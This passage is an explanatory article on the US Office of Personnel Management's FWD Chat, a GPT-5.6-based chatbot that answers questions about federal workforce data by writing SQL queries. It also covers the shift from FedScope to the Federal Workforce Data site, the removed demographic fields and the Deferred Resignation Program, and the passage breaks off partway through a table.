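# The US Office of Personnel Management's AI chatbot for federal workforce data

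## What the Office of Personnel Management records and how a chatbot can query it

On 7 October 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central human resources agency, released FWD Chat, a public chatbot that answers plain-English questions about the government's civilian workforce. It is available on OPM's statistics website, Federal Workforce Data (FWD), and covers employment, hiring, departures and workforce trends, according to OPM's *Release Notes* (2026). The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026), an article in FedScoop, a federal technology news site. OPM calls the tool a beta, meaning a working test version released to users to find out where it fails. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the agency was paying particular attention to error messages and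 to questions that FWD Chat could not answer.

The chatbot's figures come only from files that OPM already publishes. The data in those files come from forms that personnel offices across the government fill in.

### How agencies' records reach OPM

According to OPM's *Strategic Plan Fiscal Years 2026-2030* (2026), the agency's main functions are to direct human resources services, administer retirement benefits, manage health care and insurance programs, and oversee hiring and employee vetting. OPM has been a standalone agency since 1978, and its *Mission & History* traces the agency's roots to an 1883 law that created the competitive civil service.

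Federal agencies hire, promote and dismiss their own staff, and each keeps its own personnel records. OPM can count the workforce because it can require agencies to report on their employees. Part of that power comes from an executive order that President Bill Clinton signed in January 2001. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Governmentwide Accountability for Merit System Principles; Workforce Information* (2001), lets OPM's director require executive agencies to report information on their civilian employees, in the form and at the times the director chooses.

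The reports go into Enterprise Human Resources Integration (EHRI), which OPM's *Data Policy & Guidance* describes as a warehouse of personnel, payroll and training records from executive branch agencies. The workforce figures exclude military personnel and some civilians. OPM's *Data Sources* lists the civilian exclusions, which include the Postal Service, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the White House Office, the State Department's foreign service and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors.

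OPM's *Guide to Processing Personnel Actions* (2026) prescribes how agencies create personnel records. For a hiring, an office submits a request on Standard Form 52. Budget and personnel specialists approve the request, and the agency processes it in its own personnel software. Once the responsible official signs it, the request becomes a Standard Form 50, the official record of the employment.

Whoever processes the form must choose from fixed lists. A three-digit code gives the nature of the action, and its first digit gives the type: 1 for an appointment, 3 for a separation, 7 for a change of position, 8 for a change of pay. Another code identifies the law, order or regulation that authorizes the action. These codes let a computer count resignations without anyone reading the forms. But if the codes do not distinguish between two kinds of case, nobody can count them separately later.

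After each reporting period, the agency extracts the data from its system, puts them in EHRI's format and sends them to OPM by the fifth business day. OPM screens the files and returns lists of errors for the agency to correct. OPM publishes the data about five weeks after the month ends. For example, it released the March 2026 data on 6 May and the September data on 4 November. When a file arrives late, OPM publishes without it and adds it in a later release.

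### One employee in three datasets

The website draws on three EHRI datasets, which OPM defines as follows. Status lists everyone on an agency's rolls on the last day of each month, whether or not they are drawing pay. Dynamics lists the personnel actions that agencies processed in each two-week reporting period, such as hirings, promotions, awards and departures. Payroll covers employees' pay and reported time, including leave and telework, for each pay period. Agencies also submit training records, but the website does not offer them.

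Imagine a budget analyst who joins the Peace Corps on 11 March 2024, gains a promotion in July and resigns on 15 November. The three datasets would hold these rows:

| Dataset | Rows for the analyst | What the rows record |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Eight, one for the last day of each month from March to October | That the analyst was an employee on that day, with details such as occupation and salary |
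| Dynamics | Three, in March, July and November | The appointment, the promotion and the resignation |
| Payroll | About eighteen, one for each two-week pay period | Pay, and hours of leave and telework |

Status has no row for November, because the analyst had left by the 30th. Someone who started on the 2nd of a month and left on the 28th would never appear in Status, but Dynamics would contain both the arrival and the departure.

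Each dataset suits different questions. Status can show how many people the Peace Corps employs, Dynamics how many resigned, and Payroll how much its employees teleworked. Mixing them up produces wrong numbers that look reasonable. Adding up the Status rows for 2024 to find how many people worked at the Peace Corps that year, for example, would count the analyst eight times.

Someone can also stop working before the records show a departure. OPM warned in the notes to its *(Preliminary) April 2024-March 2025 Separations Dataset* that it still counted people as current employees while they were on administrative leave (paid absence from work) pending resignation, retirement or release. If the analyst had gone on such leave in August and formally resigned in November, the rows in Status and Dynamics would look the same, and only Payroll would show the difference.

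The public never sees most of the rows an analyst works with, but the data OPM publishes for download is still record-level, with one row per employee or personnel action. A chatbot can use these rows to calculate any count or average that the columns allow. A table of totals would limit it to the figures someone chose to calculate in advance.

OPM's *Data Downloads* offers three kinds of record-level file. Employment files come from Status, and a single month has more than two million rows, too many for Excel. Accessions files, which cover arrivals, and Separations files, which cover departures, come from Dynamics. The public files would include ten of the analyst's 29 or so rows: eight for employment, one for the arrival and one for the departure. The promotion has no public row, though it should show up as a higher salary in the Employment files. The payroll rows are not public either.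 Starr told FedScoop that the chatbot does not answer questions about administrative leave because OPM does not publish those data at record level.

OPM's *(Preliminary) April 2024-March 2025 Accessions Dataset*, a guide to an earlier version of the public file, lists 33 columns, including the agency, the kind of accession, the month, an age bracket, education, years of service, occupation, grade, salary and the state where the person works. None of the columns gives a name or an employee number, so a reader who found the analyst's arrival in one file and departure in another could not be certain that the two rows belonged to the same person. OPM also redacts some fields in sensitive records, under a release policy that must satisfy both the Freedom of Information Act and the Privacy Act.

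### Terms that change the count

An accession is a person's entry into federal civilian employment, and a separation is a departure from it. OPM counts new hires, transfers and rehires as accessions, and it counts retirements, resignations, terminations and deaths as separations.

A count of all accessions is larger than a count of people new to government because it includes transfers, which OPM defines as moves from one agency to another without a break of a full workday. If the budget analyst had transferred from the Peace Corps to the Department of Agriculture, the move would have counted as an accession at Agriculture, although the government as a whole had gained nobody. Someone who asks how many people the government "hired" could reasonably mean all accessions or only people new to government. OPM also included transfers to other agencies in its 2025 separations file.

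"Last year" is also ambiguous because it could mean the calendar year or the federal fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. The analyst arrived in fiscal year 2024 and left in fiscal year 2025, but both events fell in calendar year 2024.

Then there is the question of which organization to count. OPM's data have three levels:

- Department is the highest. It lists only the large agencies that fall under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990.
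- Agency is the level below. For much of the government it repeats the department's name, but the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) splits here into the Army and other components.
- Subagency is the lowest level in the data.

The Office of the Secretary of the Army, for instance, is a subagency within the Department of the Army, which is an agency within the Department of War. The Agricultural Marketing Service is a subagency of the Department of Agriculture, which is listed at both levels above it. The Peace Corps belongs to no department, so its top-level entry is "Non-CFO Act Agency".

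OPM suggests "What is the largest agency?" as one of the typical questions for Status. The answer depends on whether the ranking is by department, which counts the Army's civilians under the Department of War, or by agency, which counts the Army separately.

### Three ways a chatbot can get an answer

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot lets users type messages to a language model, and it often has other software attached. That software largely determines how far a user can rely on a figure the chatbot gives.

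Suppose that someone asks how many people joined the Peace Corps in March 2024.

A chatbot that is not connected to a data source can answer only from what its model learned in training. This works tolerably well for facts that appear in thousands of documents. Few documents are likely to give the number of people who joined one small agency in one month, so the model may well produce a plausible figure with no source behind it, leaving the user no way to check it. The model also lacks anything published after its training ended.

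Other chatbots search the web for the answer. Software copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its reply from that text. The reply can be up to date, and the user can open the same pages. But someone must already have worked out the figure and published it, because an ordinary web search is unlikely to turn up a figure that exists only as a few dozen rows in a huge download file. The model may also take a figure for the wrong period or organization from a reliable page.

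A chatbot can also run a query, which is how FWD Chat works. A query is a precise request to a database, and the standard language for writing one is SQL (Structured Query Language, often pronounced "sequel"). With invented names for the table and columns, a query for the Peace Corps question might look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM accessions
WHERE agency = 'Peace Corps'
  AND month = '2024-03';
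```

In English, the query counts the rows in the accessions table where the agency is the Peace Corps and the month is March 2024. The language model writes the query, a task called text-to-SQL. The database then counts the rows, and the model puts the result into a sentence. This works even if nobody has published the total, and the same query on the same data returns the same number every time.

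The database will correctly count whatever the query specifies, but the model may have translated the question badly. The query above includes transfers, which is wrong if the user wanted only people new to government. A query on the Employment table would count everyone on the Peace Corps' rolls at the end of March, including the budget analyst but also people who had been there for years. Either query would return a whole number with nothing to indicate a mistake.

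Users can check for errors by viewing the query behind an answer. Each successful answer in FWD Chat comes with a "How was this generated" panel, which contains the exact SQL, according to FedScoop. Users who can't read SQL can still use the panel to check the dataset, filters and time period, including whether "last year" meant the fiscal year.

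## How the Federal Workforce Data website replaced FedScope

Before 2026, people looked up federal workforce statistics on FedScope, a website that OPM opened in the fall of 2000. It presented much of its data as "cubes", sets of totals that users could break down by agency, occupation and other categories. In *Saying goodbye is such sweet sorrow, but alas we must move FWD*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), called FedScope the first central online source of federal employment data. He also wrote that its data were months out of date, its interface still looked like it was from 2000, and the system was too hard to use.

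OPM says FedScope's updates were delayed by six months or more. The delay mattered more once the new Trump administration began cutting staff across the government in January 2025. By early summer, FedScope's newest figures were still from the previous fall.

### From the announcement to the launch

OPM announced a redesign of FedScope on 1 July 2025. In its press release, OPM said the Biden administration had neglected FedScope and promised a new site by the fall. In the meantime, OPM added data through March 2025 to the existing site.

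The Trump administration had also weakened FedScope by cutting its staff. Bloomberg Law's *Employee Race Data Wiped From Federal Human Resources Website* (2025) reported in April that nearly all of the half-dozen analysts and statisticians who compiled the data had lost their jobs or taken incentives to resign. FedScope was never meant to track staff in real time, and its data took a few months to publish, according to Abigail Haddad, a former data scientist at the Department of Homeland Security and the Army, cited in FedManager's *Federal Workforce Data Website FedScope to Get a Redesign Amid Workforce Upheaval*.

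The March 2025 data showed 2,289,472 employees, only 1.0 percent fewer than in September 2024. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that works to improve government, warned against drawing strong conclusions from this small drop. The group explains in *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* that the total still included people on administrative leave whom agencies planned to remove, among them almost the entire staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). OPM had also begun to group dismissals for conduct or performance with deaths under "other separations".

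OPM began building the replacement in-house in August but missed the fall deadline. A notice on FedScope's front page then gave January 2026 as the new date. The newest data on that page was still from March 2025.

The Federal Workforce Data website opened on 8 January 2026 with data through November 2025, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. OPM closed FedScope on 28 January.

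### What the new site added

The largest change was that OPM now publishes new data every month. A Data Quality page also lists the files that agencies have not yet sent and the fields with many errors. FedScope did not provide such detailed information.

OPM also began to publish figures on five subjects that FedScope had not covered:

- how many employees are eligible to retire
- the use of administrative leave
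- telework and remote work hours
- the distribution of performance ratings
- federal recruitment, using data from the government's job site, USAJOBS

Users get the leave and telework figures only as charts and tables. According to MeriTalk, these show that telework and remote work hours fell by 75.2 percent between January and October 2025, after President Trump ordered most federal employees back to the office full-time.

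In May 2026 OPM added Table Builder, which lets users make their own tables without downloading anything. On 1 July it opened an application programming interface (API), which lets computer programs request data directly. The API covers the Employment, Accessions and Separations files and requires no account or password. OPM also supplies sample code in R and Python. Researchers can now write a script to fetch the latest separations data every month, which previously required downloading each file by hand.

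A script can also request a particular version of a file, which matters because OPM revises past months as late records arrive. By October, the file of accessions for June 2026 was on its fourth version, so two people who counted June's new arrivals from different versions could get different totals.

FWD Chat joined these tools in October.

### The demographic fields OPM removed

FWD leaves out the data FedScope had on employees' race and national origin, ethnicity, gender and disability status. OPM says it made these omissions to comply with executive orders and memos.

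OPM deleted FedScope's section on race first, in April 2025, well before the new site existed. Visitors who looked for it got an error message. FedManager linked the removal to Trump's orders to end diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility programs across the government.

On 29 May 2025, OPM and the White House Domestic Policy Council issued a broader instruction in a memo called the Merit Hiring Plan. They told agencies not to use statistics on race, sex, ethnicity or national origin in decisions about hiring, recruitment, retention or promotion. They also told agencies to stop "developing or disseminating" information on their workforces' makeup by race, sex, color, religion or national origin, according to NOTUS's *Trump Admin’s New ‘Loyalty Test’ Hiring Plan Nixes Demographic Data Collection*. The memo came too late to explain the April deletion, and that list does not include disability.

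OPM still holds the data. Federal law requires it to report to Congress every year on the makeup of the workforce, and it did so in March 2026 in its *FY25 Federal Equal Opportunity Recruitment Program (FEORP) Annual Report* (2026). On 30 September 2025, 45.7 percent of employees were women, 18.3 percent were Black and 12.5 percent reported a disability. The report's totals imply that the number of women had fallen about 6.3 percent in a year and the number of men about 4.5 percent. In the report's introduction, Kupor offered to work with Congress to end FEORP.

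The annual report is a poor substitute for the missing fields. It gives government-wide percentages for a single day, so a reader cannot find out, for example, how many of the people who left the Department of Education were women. It also predates much of the largest wave of departures. The report counts 2,190,219 employees at the end of September 2025, and by the end of November there were about 105,000 fewer.

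The removal has already limited what outsiders can study. Pew Research Center (2026) noted in March that it could no longer get the data on gender, race, ethnicity and disability that had been available for a similar analysis in January 2025. In October the Washington Post reported that Black employees were hit hardest by some metrics (quoted in Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump*, 2026), but nobody can check that on FWD. A public archive in Ann Arbor, Michigan, has some of the older figures, listed under OPM's name. They are copies of FedScope tables that someone saved between 28 March and 15 April 2025, around the time the race section disappeared.

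### The Deferred Resignation Program

Many of the departures in the new data came through the Deferred Resignation Program (DRP), under which employees agreed to resign at a later date and kept their pay until then. OPM emailed the offer to federal workers on 28 January 2025 (*Original Email to Employees*, 2025). Anyone who accepted would keep full pay and benefits until 30 September, whatever their workload, and would not have to return to the office. OPM told employees they were not expected to work during this period and could take a second job, according to JURIST's *US nonprofit reports government spent over $11B to buyout federal workers* (2026).

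The government-wide offer closed on 12 February, as OPM's *Fork in the Road* records. Some agencies later made similar offers. People about to become eligible for retirement could stay on the payroll until 31 December.

The program distorted the statistics for most of 2025 because employees on leave stayed in the headcount until they formally left. An agency could lose much of its working staff while its official headcount barely changed.

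Resignations under the program are otherwise ordinary resignations, so OPM needed a way to distinguish them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that agencies had to add another legal authority code to the record of each DRP departure. FWD can therefore list "Resignation (DRP)" and "Retirement - Early (DRP)" as separate categories.

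Not everyone who accepted the offer left under the program. GAO collected data from 22 large agencies, which had approved about 144,000 employees for deferred resignation in the first half of 2025. About 129,000 of them left under the program that year. Some of the others changed their minds or turned out to be ineligible. Agencies also canceled some approvals to avoid losing critical staff, and some employees left by another route, such as early retirement. FWD's total, which covers more agencies and a longer period, had reached 141,084 by September 2026, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes*. OPM expects to add more departures as agencies finish processing their own programs.

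The deferred resignation program remains disputed. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, used OPM data to estimate that the government spent $11.1 billion to $15.1 billion through March 2026 paying people in the program not to work. Kupor (2025), in *What They Got Wrong About the Deferred Resignation Program*, had already rejected Senate Democrats' similar charge that the program wasted taxpayers' money.

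Whether the jobs stayed empty is also contested. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on an analysis that OPM disputed. OPM countered that, by the same analysis, agencies had not replaced around 85 percent of those who left. The two figures are compatible, since 20,600 is about 15 percent of the 141,084 who left, and the disagreement is over whether that share is large.

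### What the data showed about the cuts

*US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that when FWD opened, it showed a workforce of 2,084,618 people, the lowest since 2015. The site also showed 322,049 separations since Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and a net loss of nearly 220,000 employees. Those figures did not yet include all DRP departures.

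From 20 January 2025 to September 2026, 258,108 more people left the federal workforce than joined it. OPM calculates this net change by subtracting separations from accessions. The September data lack some Department of War records, so the figure may change slightly.

Most of the fall took place in 2025. The 22 agencies that reported to GAO had nearly 256,000 fewer employees in early January 2026 than at the end of 2024, a drop of more than 11 percent. They had lost about 378,000 people and hired 127,000. (Most of the remaining difference comes from employees who moved in or out of unpaid status, such as unpaid leave.)

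The government-wide total has been steadier since then, but there are large differences between occupations. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with the same months from 2015 to 2024. People were leaving at about the usual rate, and hiring was about a quarter below normal. But the government had hired one food inspector, when it would typically have hired nearly 300, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six claims examiners instead of about 1,000. Haddad, an experienced analyst, goes through each monthly release with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which provides some of the help that FWD Chat is supposed to give less experienced users.

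### Praise, criticism and an early use

The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data, welcomed the site the day it launched. Its president, Nick Hart, said modernizing FedScope was long overdue and praised the new site's timeliness and accessibility. The Data Foundation (2026) also highlighted the record-level downloads and the historical data going back to fiscal year 2005. Its statement does not mention the missing demographic fields.

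The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, found the new data useful but objected to how late they came. According to CBPP's *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, the government published no official account of where the cuts had been made until January 2026. OPM had given some totals before then. In December 2025 Kupor wrote on X that about 317,000 people would leave that year, and Bloomberg News' *Federal workforce's toll after a year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) called the post the most detailed official accounting to date. But Congress funds particular agencies and programs, and it could not tell from a national total which of them had lost staff.

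The breakdown by agency mattered because staff losses varied widely, even within a department. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by only 2 percent between January and November 2025, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of it, lost 14 percent of its staff. The National Science Foundation lost 28 percent while Congress was considering cutting its budget by only 3 percent. The president's budget had proposed reducing the federal workforce by about 140,000, but about 220,000 jobs were gone by November.

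In 2025, outsiders had to piece such figures together from press releases, court filings and news reports. The best public tally came from the Partnership for Public Service, and CBPP estimates that it captured only about two-thirds of the departures the administration had announced. OPM's new schedule largely fixes the problem for the future, but it could not help Congress in 2025, when most of the employees left.

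Outside auditors can use the site to find workforce numbers that agencies don't provide. For a June 2026 study, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent 24 agencies spreadsheets to fill in with their workforce numbers. The Small Business Administration and USAID did not fill theirs in, so GAO took their numbers from the Federal Workforce Data website. USAID had gone from 4,895 employees at the end of 2024 to 258 in January 2026.

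A month later GAO used the site to examine OPM. GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) found that the agency had lost 1,052 people, or 35 percent of its staff, between the end of December 2024 and the end of March 2026. Of those who left, 59 percent took deferred resignation, and 57 percent had at least 11 years of service. OPM's budget documents show that the office of the chief information officer, which manages the agency's computer systems, shrank by 49 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, measured in full-time positions.

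GAO had also asked OPM why it had closed or merged offices and how it planned its staffing. OPM commented on a draft but provided none of the documents, and it did not agree to a meeting or answer written questions. GAO could use OPM's public data to count departures, but without this information it could not fully explain why OPM had made the changes or how they affected OPM's work.

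## The release of FWD Chat in October 2026

FWD Chat opened to the public on 7 October 2026 as part of version 1.16.0 of the Federal Workforce Data website. According to OPM's release notes, the same version added the workforce data for August and a redesigned homepage. OPM released version 1.16.1 the same day to fix how the chatbot displayed on phones.

The new homepage, OPM's *Federal workforce data, open to everyone*, has a box near the top where visitors can type a question. Below the box, the page has ready-made charts on common topics and a link to Table Builder, the tool for making custom tables. In late November the box still had a beta label.

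FWD Chat lets users start with their own words. Before October, users of the site had to know OPM's terms for what they wanted. To find out how many people had quit, for example, they needed to know that resignations are a category within the Separations data.

### What a user sees

Users who don't know what to ask can begin with a sample prompt. FedScoop lists three, on last year's hirings, average pay in each state and the most common types of separation. FWD Chat cannot yet combine data from different tables, but each of these questions needs only one file: Accessions for hirings, Employment for pay and Separations for departures.

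The first sample prompt leaves open whether transfers count as hirings and which kind of year the user means.

FWD Chat's answer includes a written description of the result and suggested follow-up questions. Users can export the result as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. This is much easier than downloading the full Employment file for a given month.

Users can also open the result in Table Builder and adjust it. Table Builder uses the same data but lets people choose the filters themselves, so they can use it to check the chatbot. The most reliable check is to build the table from scratch, because a result opened from the chat could keep a mistaken filter.

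FedScoop's description of the "How was this generated?" panel mentions the exact SQL query, while OPM's release notes describe the panel as a place to review the dataset, measure, filters and time period. The measure is what the query calculates, such as a number of employees or an average salary. The two descriptions are compatible, since an SQL query specifies all four items. But a plain list of these items would be far more helpful than the query alone to a user who can't read SQL.

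Another page, "How FWD Chat works", explains how the tool interprets questions, how its results use official OPM data and how users can verify an answer.

### How OPM built and tested it

Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the project took roughly three months. That would put its start in early July, by which time his office had lost about half of its positions since fiscal year 2024.

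Table Builder and the API use the same EHRI datasets as the chatbot, so the record-level data were already in a form that software could search. OPM still had to connect a language model to the data and make the model's answers useful.

FWD Chat uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models had become available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has authorization from FedRAMP, the government's security review program for cloud services. By the time FWD Chat opened, OpenAI was offering agencies a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 may be good enough for this job because it has to translate questions into queries, not remember workforce figures.

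Outside users tested the chatbot during development, including Abigail Haddad, the data scientist who analyzes OPM's monthly releases. Haddad told FedScoop that OPM had made improvements after the testing, and that FWD Chat did better when Haddad repeated one of the queries. This suggests that OPM acted on what the testers found, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because it concerns a single query and a better answer can still be wrong.

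According to Starr, most of the refinement before release went into balancing conversational replies against answers directly from the data. Getting the written description right took trial and error. If it is too brief, users may not realize what the number counts, and if it is too chatty, the model may add something the data don't support.

### Data without commentary

Starr told FedScoop that FWD Chat is meant to report the data, "not to offer commentary or policy recommendations." If someone asks whether the government has enough food inspectors, for example, the chatbot should give the number of inspectors and leave the judgment to the user.

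This rule is harder to follow than it sounds because commentary includes both calling a fall in staff "alarming" and giving a reason for it that isn't in the data. OPM's files can show that someone resigned under the Deferred Resignation Program, but not why they accepted the offer.

OPM has a particular reason to be careful because it took part in the events the data describe. It sent out the deferred resignation offer, and Kupor has publicly defended the program. If FWD Chat commented on the resulting departures, readers could reasonably take its comments as OPM's official position.

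The rule cannot make every answer neutral, because someone still has to decide what to count. For example, the website lists resignations under the program separately from other resignations. The most common type of separation could depend on whether FWD Chat combines them, even if the description contains no opinion.

### First reactions

Gabe Menchaca, who worked on workforce policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the chatbot was "a great step forward for usability." Menchaca is now a senior policy analyst at the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He also praised OPM for working over the previous three to four years to make its data products easier to use, a period that began well before the second Trump administration.

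Menchaca praised how easy the chatbot is to use. Other workforce experts were more concerned about what OPM's data leave out, including a count of the probationary employees dismissed in 2025.

### OPM's wider use of AI

A year before the release, Kupor considered public comments on proposed regulations the "obvious" place to use AI, since staff did not need to read 40,000 comments by hand (Government Executive, 2025). He also suggested that AI could handle questions to OPM's call center or help federal employees understand their health insurance options. He said OPM would not replace people with a bot, and he wanted ideas to come from the staff instead of starting with an agency-wide AI strategy.

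Starr said at a conference that more than 70 percent of OPM's staff were actively using at least one large language model by September 2026. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that staff could choose from ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. One employee was using AI to sort through thousands of pages of training material for a project to merge 119 human resources computer systems into one. Others had built internal dashboards and rewritten the customer management software at the contact centers for retirement services.

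Staff opinions of OPM's AI tools were mixed. In a June survey, the tools received a net promoter score of 17.9 on a scale from -100 to 100. This score is the percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend something minus the percentage who are unlikely to. The director's office gave the highest score, 95.7, and the human capital office gave 64.1, so some other offices must have been much less enthusiastic.

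#### The September agreement with OpenAI

OPM can buy OpenAI's services through a government-wide agreement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced the agreement on 10 September 2026. It replaced an earlier $1-a-year offer. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that the earlier offer was one of three AI deals due to expire at the end of September.

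Under the new terms, agencies pay for what they use. GSA says they get a 50 percent discount on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with no minimum order. The license fee, normally $15 per user per month, is waived, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and is also open to state, local and tribal governments.

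FWD Chat opened six days after these terms took effect, but it is unclear whether OPM pays for the chatbot's model under this agreement. If it does, each question from the public adds to OPM's bill.

The other two expiring deals covered Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Starr said he wanted to keep offering OPM's staff several tools, so they could switch to whichever was best and vendors would have to compete for the agency's business.

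#### Starr's plans for OPM

Starr has argued that government is too cautious about new technology. In an interview with MeriTalk, he described the chief information officer's job as designing what a digital government could look like, and he called for a culture that rewards measured risk. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, he gave the example of a human resources employee who tries AI and risks being accused of misusing it, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. Without a clear policy, he wrote, many people freeze.

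A week after FWD Chat opened, OPM was promoting another online project, a refresh of the government's pay tables. Starr described the refresh as part of a plan to "make every part of the federal experience tech-first" (Heckman, 2026, *OPM revamps online pay tables, spearheads AI adoption across federal workforce*).

FWD Chat carries a different risk from the AI tools that OPM's staff use in their work, because its answers go straight to the public on an official government website. An employee who gets a bad draft from ChatGPT can correct it before anyone else reads it.

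### Updates since the release

Starr told FedScoop that OPM would collect feedback for a month and use it to improve the chatbot in later releases. He said the tool was updated twice a month and that such a quick pace was still relatively new for government. When the website opened in January, Kupor had promised new features every month and improvements based on users' feedback.

OPM's release notes give the following history from mid-June to 23 November:

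| Date in 2026 | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 1.10.0 | New page on labor unions and bargaining units |
| 22 June | 1.10.1 | Minor fixes |
| 1 July | 1.11.0 | API and May data |
| 15 July | 1.12.0 | Search tool for the codes used in personnel actions |
| 5 August | 1.13.0 | June data |
| 2 September | 1.14.0 | July data and additional June records |
| 16 September | 1.15.0 | Updated code lists |
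| 7 October | 1.16.0 and 1.16.1 | FWD Chat, new homepage, August data and a fix for phones |
| 4 November | 1.17.0 | September data and updated code lists |

OPM kept to two release dates a month in July and September, but not in August or October. The next version came out on 4 November, four weeks after the chatbot's launch, and no other had followed by 23 November.

The November release notes do not mention FWD Chat. They include a general line about fixing minor bugs and design issues, which could cover the chatbot, but that line appears in almost every release. OPM may also have made unlisted changes to the chatbot, such as rewriting the instructions it gives the model. A major new feature would probably have been listed, though, since the notes include changes to the personnel code search tool as small as repaired links and a deleted duplicate code.

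OPM had not listed any improvements in early November, but this did not necessarily break its promise, because the month set aside for feedback was only just ending. Two and a half weeks later, it still had not announced any changes based on user feedback.

### No published accuracy test or usage figures

By late November OPM had not published an accuracy test of FWD Chat or any figures on how many people used it.

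Federal policy probably does not require OPM to test FWD Chat. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it. In August, FedScoop reported on a memo in which OPM concluded that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are not high-impact. A chatbot that reports public statistics would be even less likely to qualify.

An accuracy test would still be fairly easy to run. OPM could write a few hundred questions, find the correct answers in Table Builder, and publish the percentage that FWD Chat got right. It could repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions, to check that a fix for one kind of question had not made the answers to another kind worse.

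User feedback is a poor way to find wrong numbers, because people are much less likely to notice a plausible but incorrect number than an error message or a failure to answer. Starr said that OPM was watching for error messages and unanswered questions. The website's general feedback form, *Federal Workforce Data (FWD) site feedback*, asks visitors to rate the site from 1 to 5 and say whether they found what they needed, so someone who did not realize a number was wrong could give the site a 5 and answer yes.

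Usage figures matter because OPM has previously run a workforce data tool without knowing whether agencies used it. OPM launched the Cyber Workforce Dashboard in 2023 to give agencies a government-wide view of cybersecurity staff and let them compare their own workforces with others. Like FWD Chat, it draws on EHRI data, and it has separate versions for agencies and the public.

GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examined six randomly selected agencies' use of the dashboard. Only the General Services Administration was using it, mainly for workforce planning. The other five, the Departments of Justice, State and the Treasury, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation, were not using it, and neither was OPM. All six reported problems, including difficulties with access and with the dashboard's functions.

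OPM had gathered some usage data after the launch, but three years later it did not know how many of the almost 20 other agencies with access had stopped using the dashboard or had never used it. It had not asked for feedback and could not give an exact cost, though officials said spending had been minimal. GAO recommended that OPM collect this information and then decide whether to improve the dashboard or close it. OPM partially agreed and said it would work with two White House offices to decide what to do.

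OPM has avoided one of these mistakes with FWD Chat by asking for feedback from the first day. But outsiders would find it harder to learn whether anyone uses the chatbot. GAO could interview officials at the agencies OPM had built the dashboard for, whereas FWD Chat is open to anyone. Only OPM can count how many questions people ask and how many go unanswered.

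## How a question in English becomes a number

FWD Chat's sample prompts include a question about how many federal employees the government hired last year. OPM's tables have no column for "hired" or "last year", so the model has to choose a dataset, a measure, a period and any filters that match the question, and then write an SQL query that specifies them.

### Choosing what to count

People using OPM's *Table Builder* make the same choices by hand and so notice each one, whereas a chatbot user can get an answer without knowing that any choices were made.

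The dataset for this question is Accessions. OPM gives almost the same question as a typical use of Dynamics, the source of the Accessions file. The phrase "federal employees" could lead a model to the Employment table instead, but its rows for December 2025 would give a count of about two million. Subtracting the headcount at the start of the year from the headcount at the end would give a negative number of hires, because the workforce shrank in 2025.

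The query counts rows. Each row is a personnel action, so someone who joined the Peace Corps in February, left in June and joined the Department of Agriculture in September would count twice. The public files have no employee numbers, so the query cannot merge the two rows. The result is the number of accessions rather than people, although few people are likely to have more than one accession in a year.

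The question names no agency, occupation or state, so the query may not need a filter. But if the user doesn't count transfers as people "hired", the query needs a filter to exclude them.

That leaves the period. Each accession has a month in which it took effect, stored as a six-digit number, so March 2025 is 202503. If "last year" means calendar year 2025, the query could look like this:

```sql
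SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM accessions
WHERE personnel_action_effective_date_yyyymm
      BETWEEN 202501 AND 202512;
```

This query is an illustration, not OPM's own. The long column name comes from *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal*, an unofficial guide to OPM's downloadable files, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. `BETWEEN` includes both endpoints, so the total includes both January and December.

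The query uses the month in which each accession took effect because agencies sometimes file late, so a December hire can appear in a later month's file. *Federal accessions by department*, an independent set of charts based on the same data, also assigns late-filed hires to the month they started. Counting only the rows in the twelve files for 2025 could miss them.

### One question with several valid answers

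Suppose that the Accessions table had only eight rows, for five new hires, two transfers and one rehire. Four reasonable queries would count them as follows:

| Month | Kind of accession | Calendar 2025 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | New hires only, calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | New hire | | Yes | | |
| February 2025 | New hire | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| March 2025 | Transfer | Yes | Yes | | |
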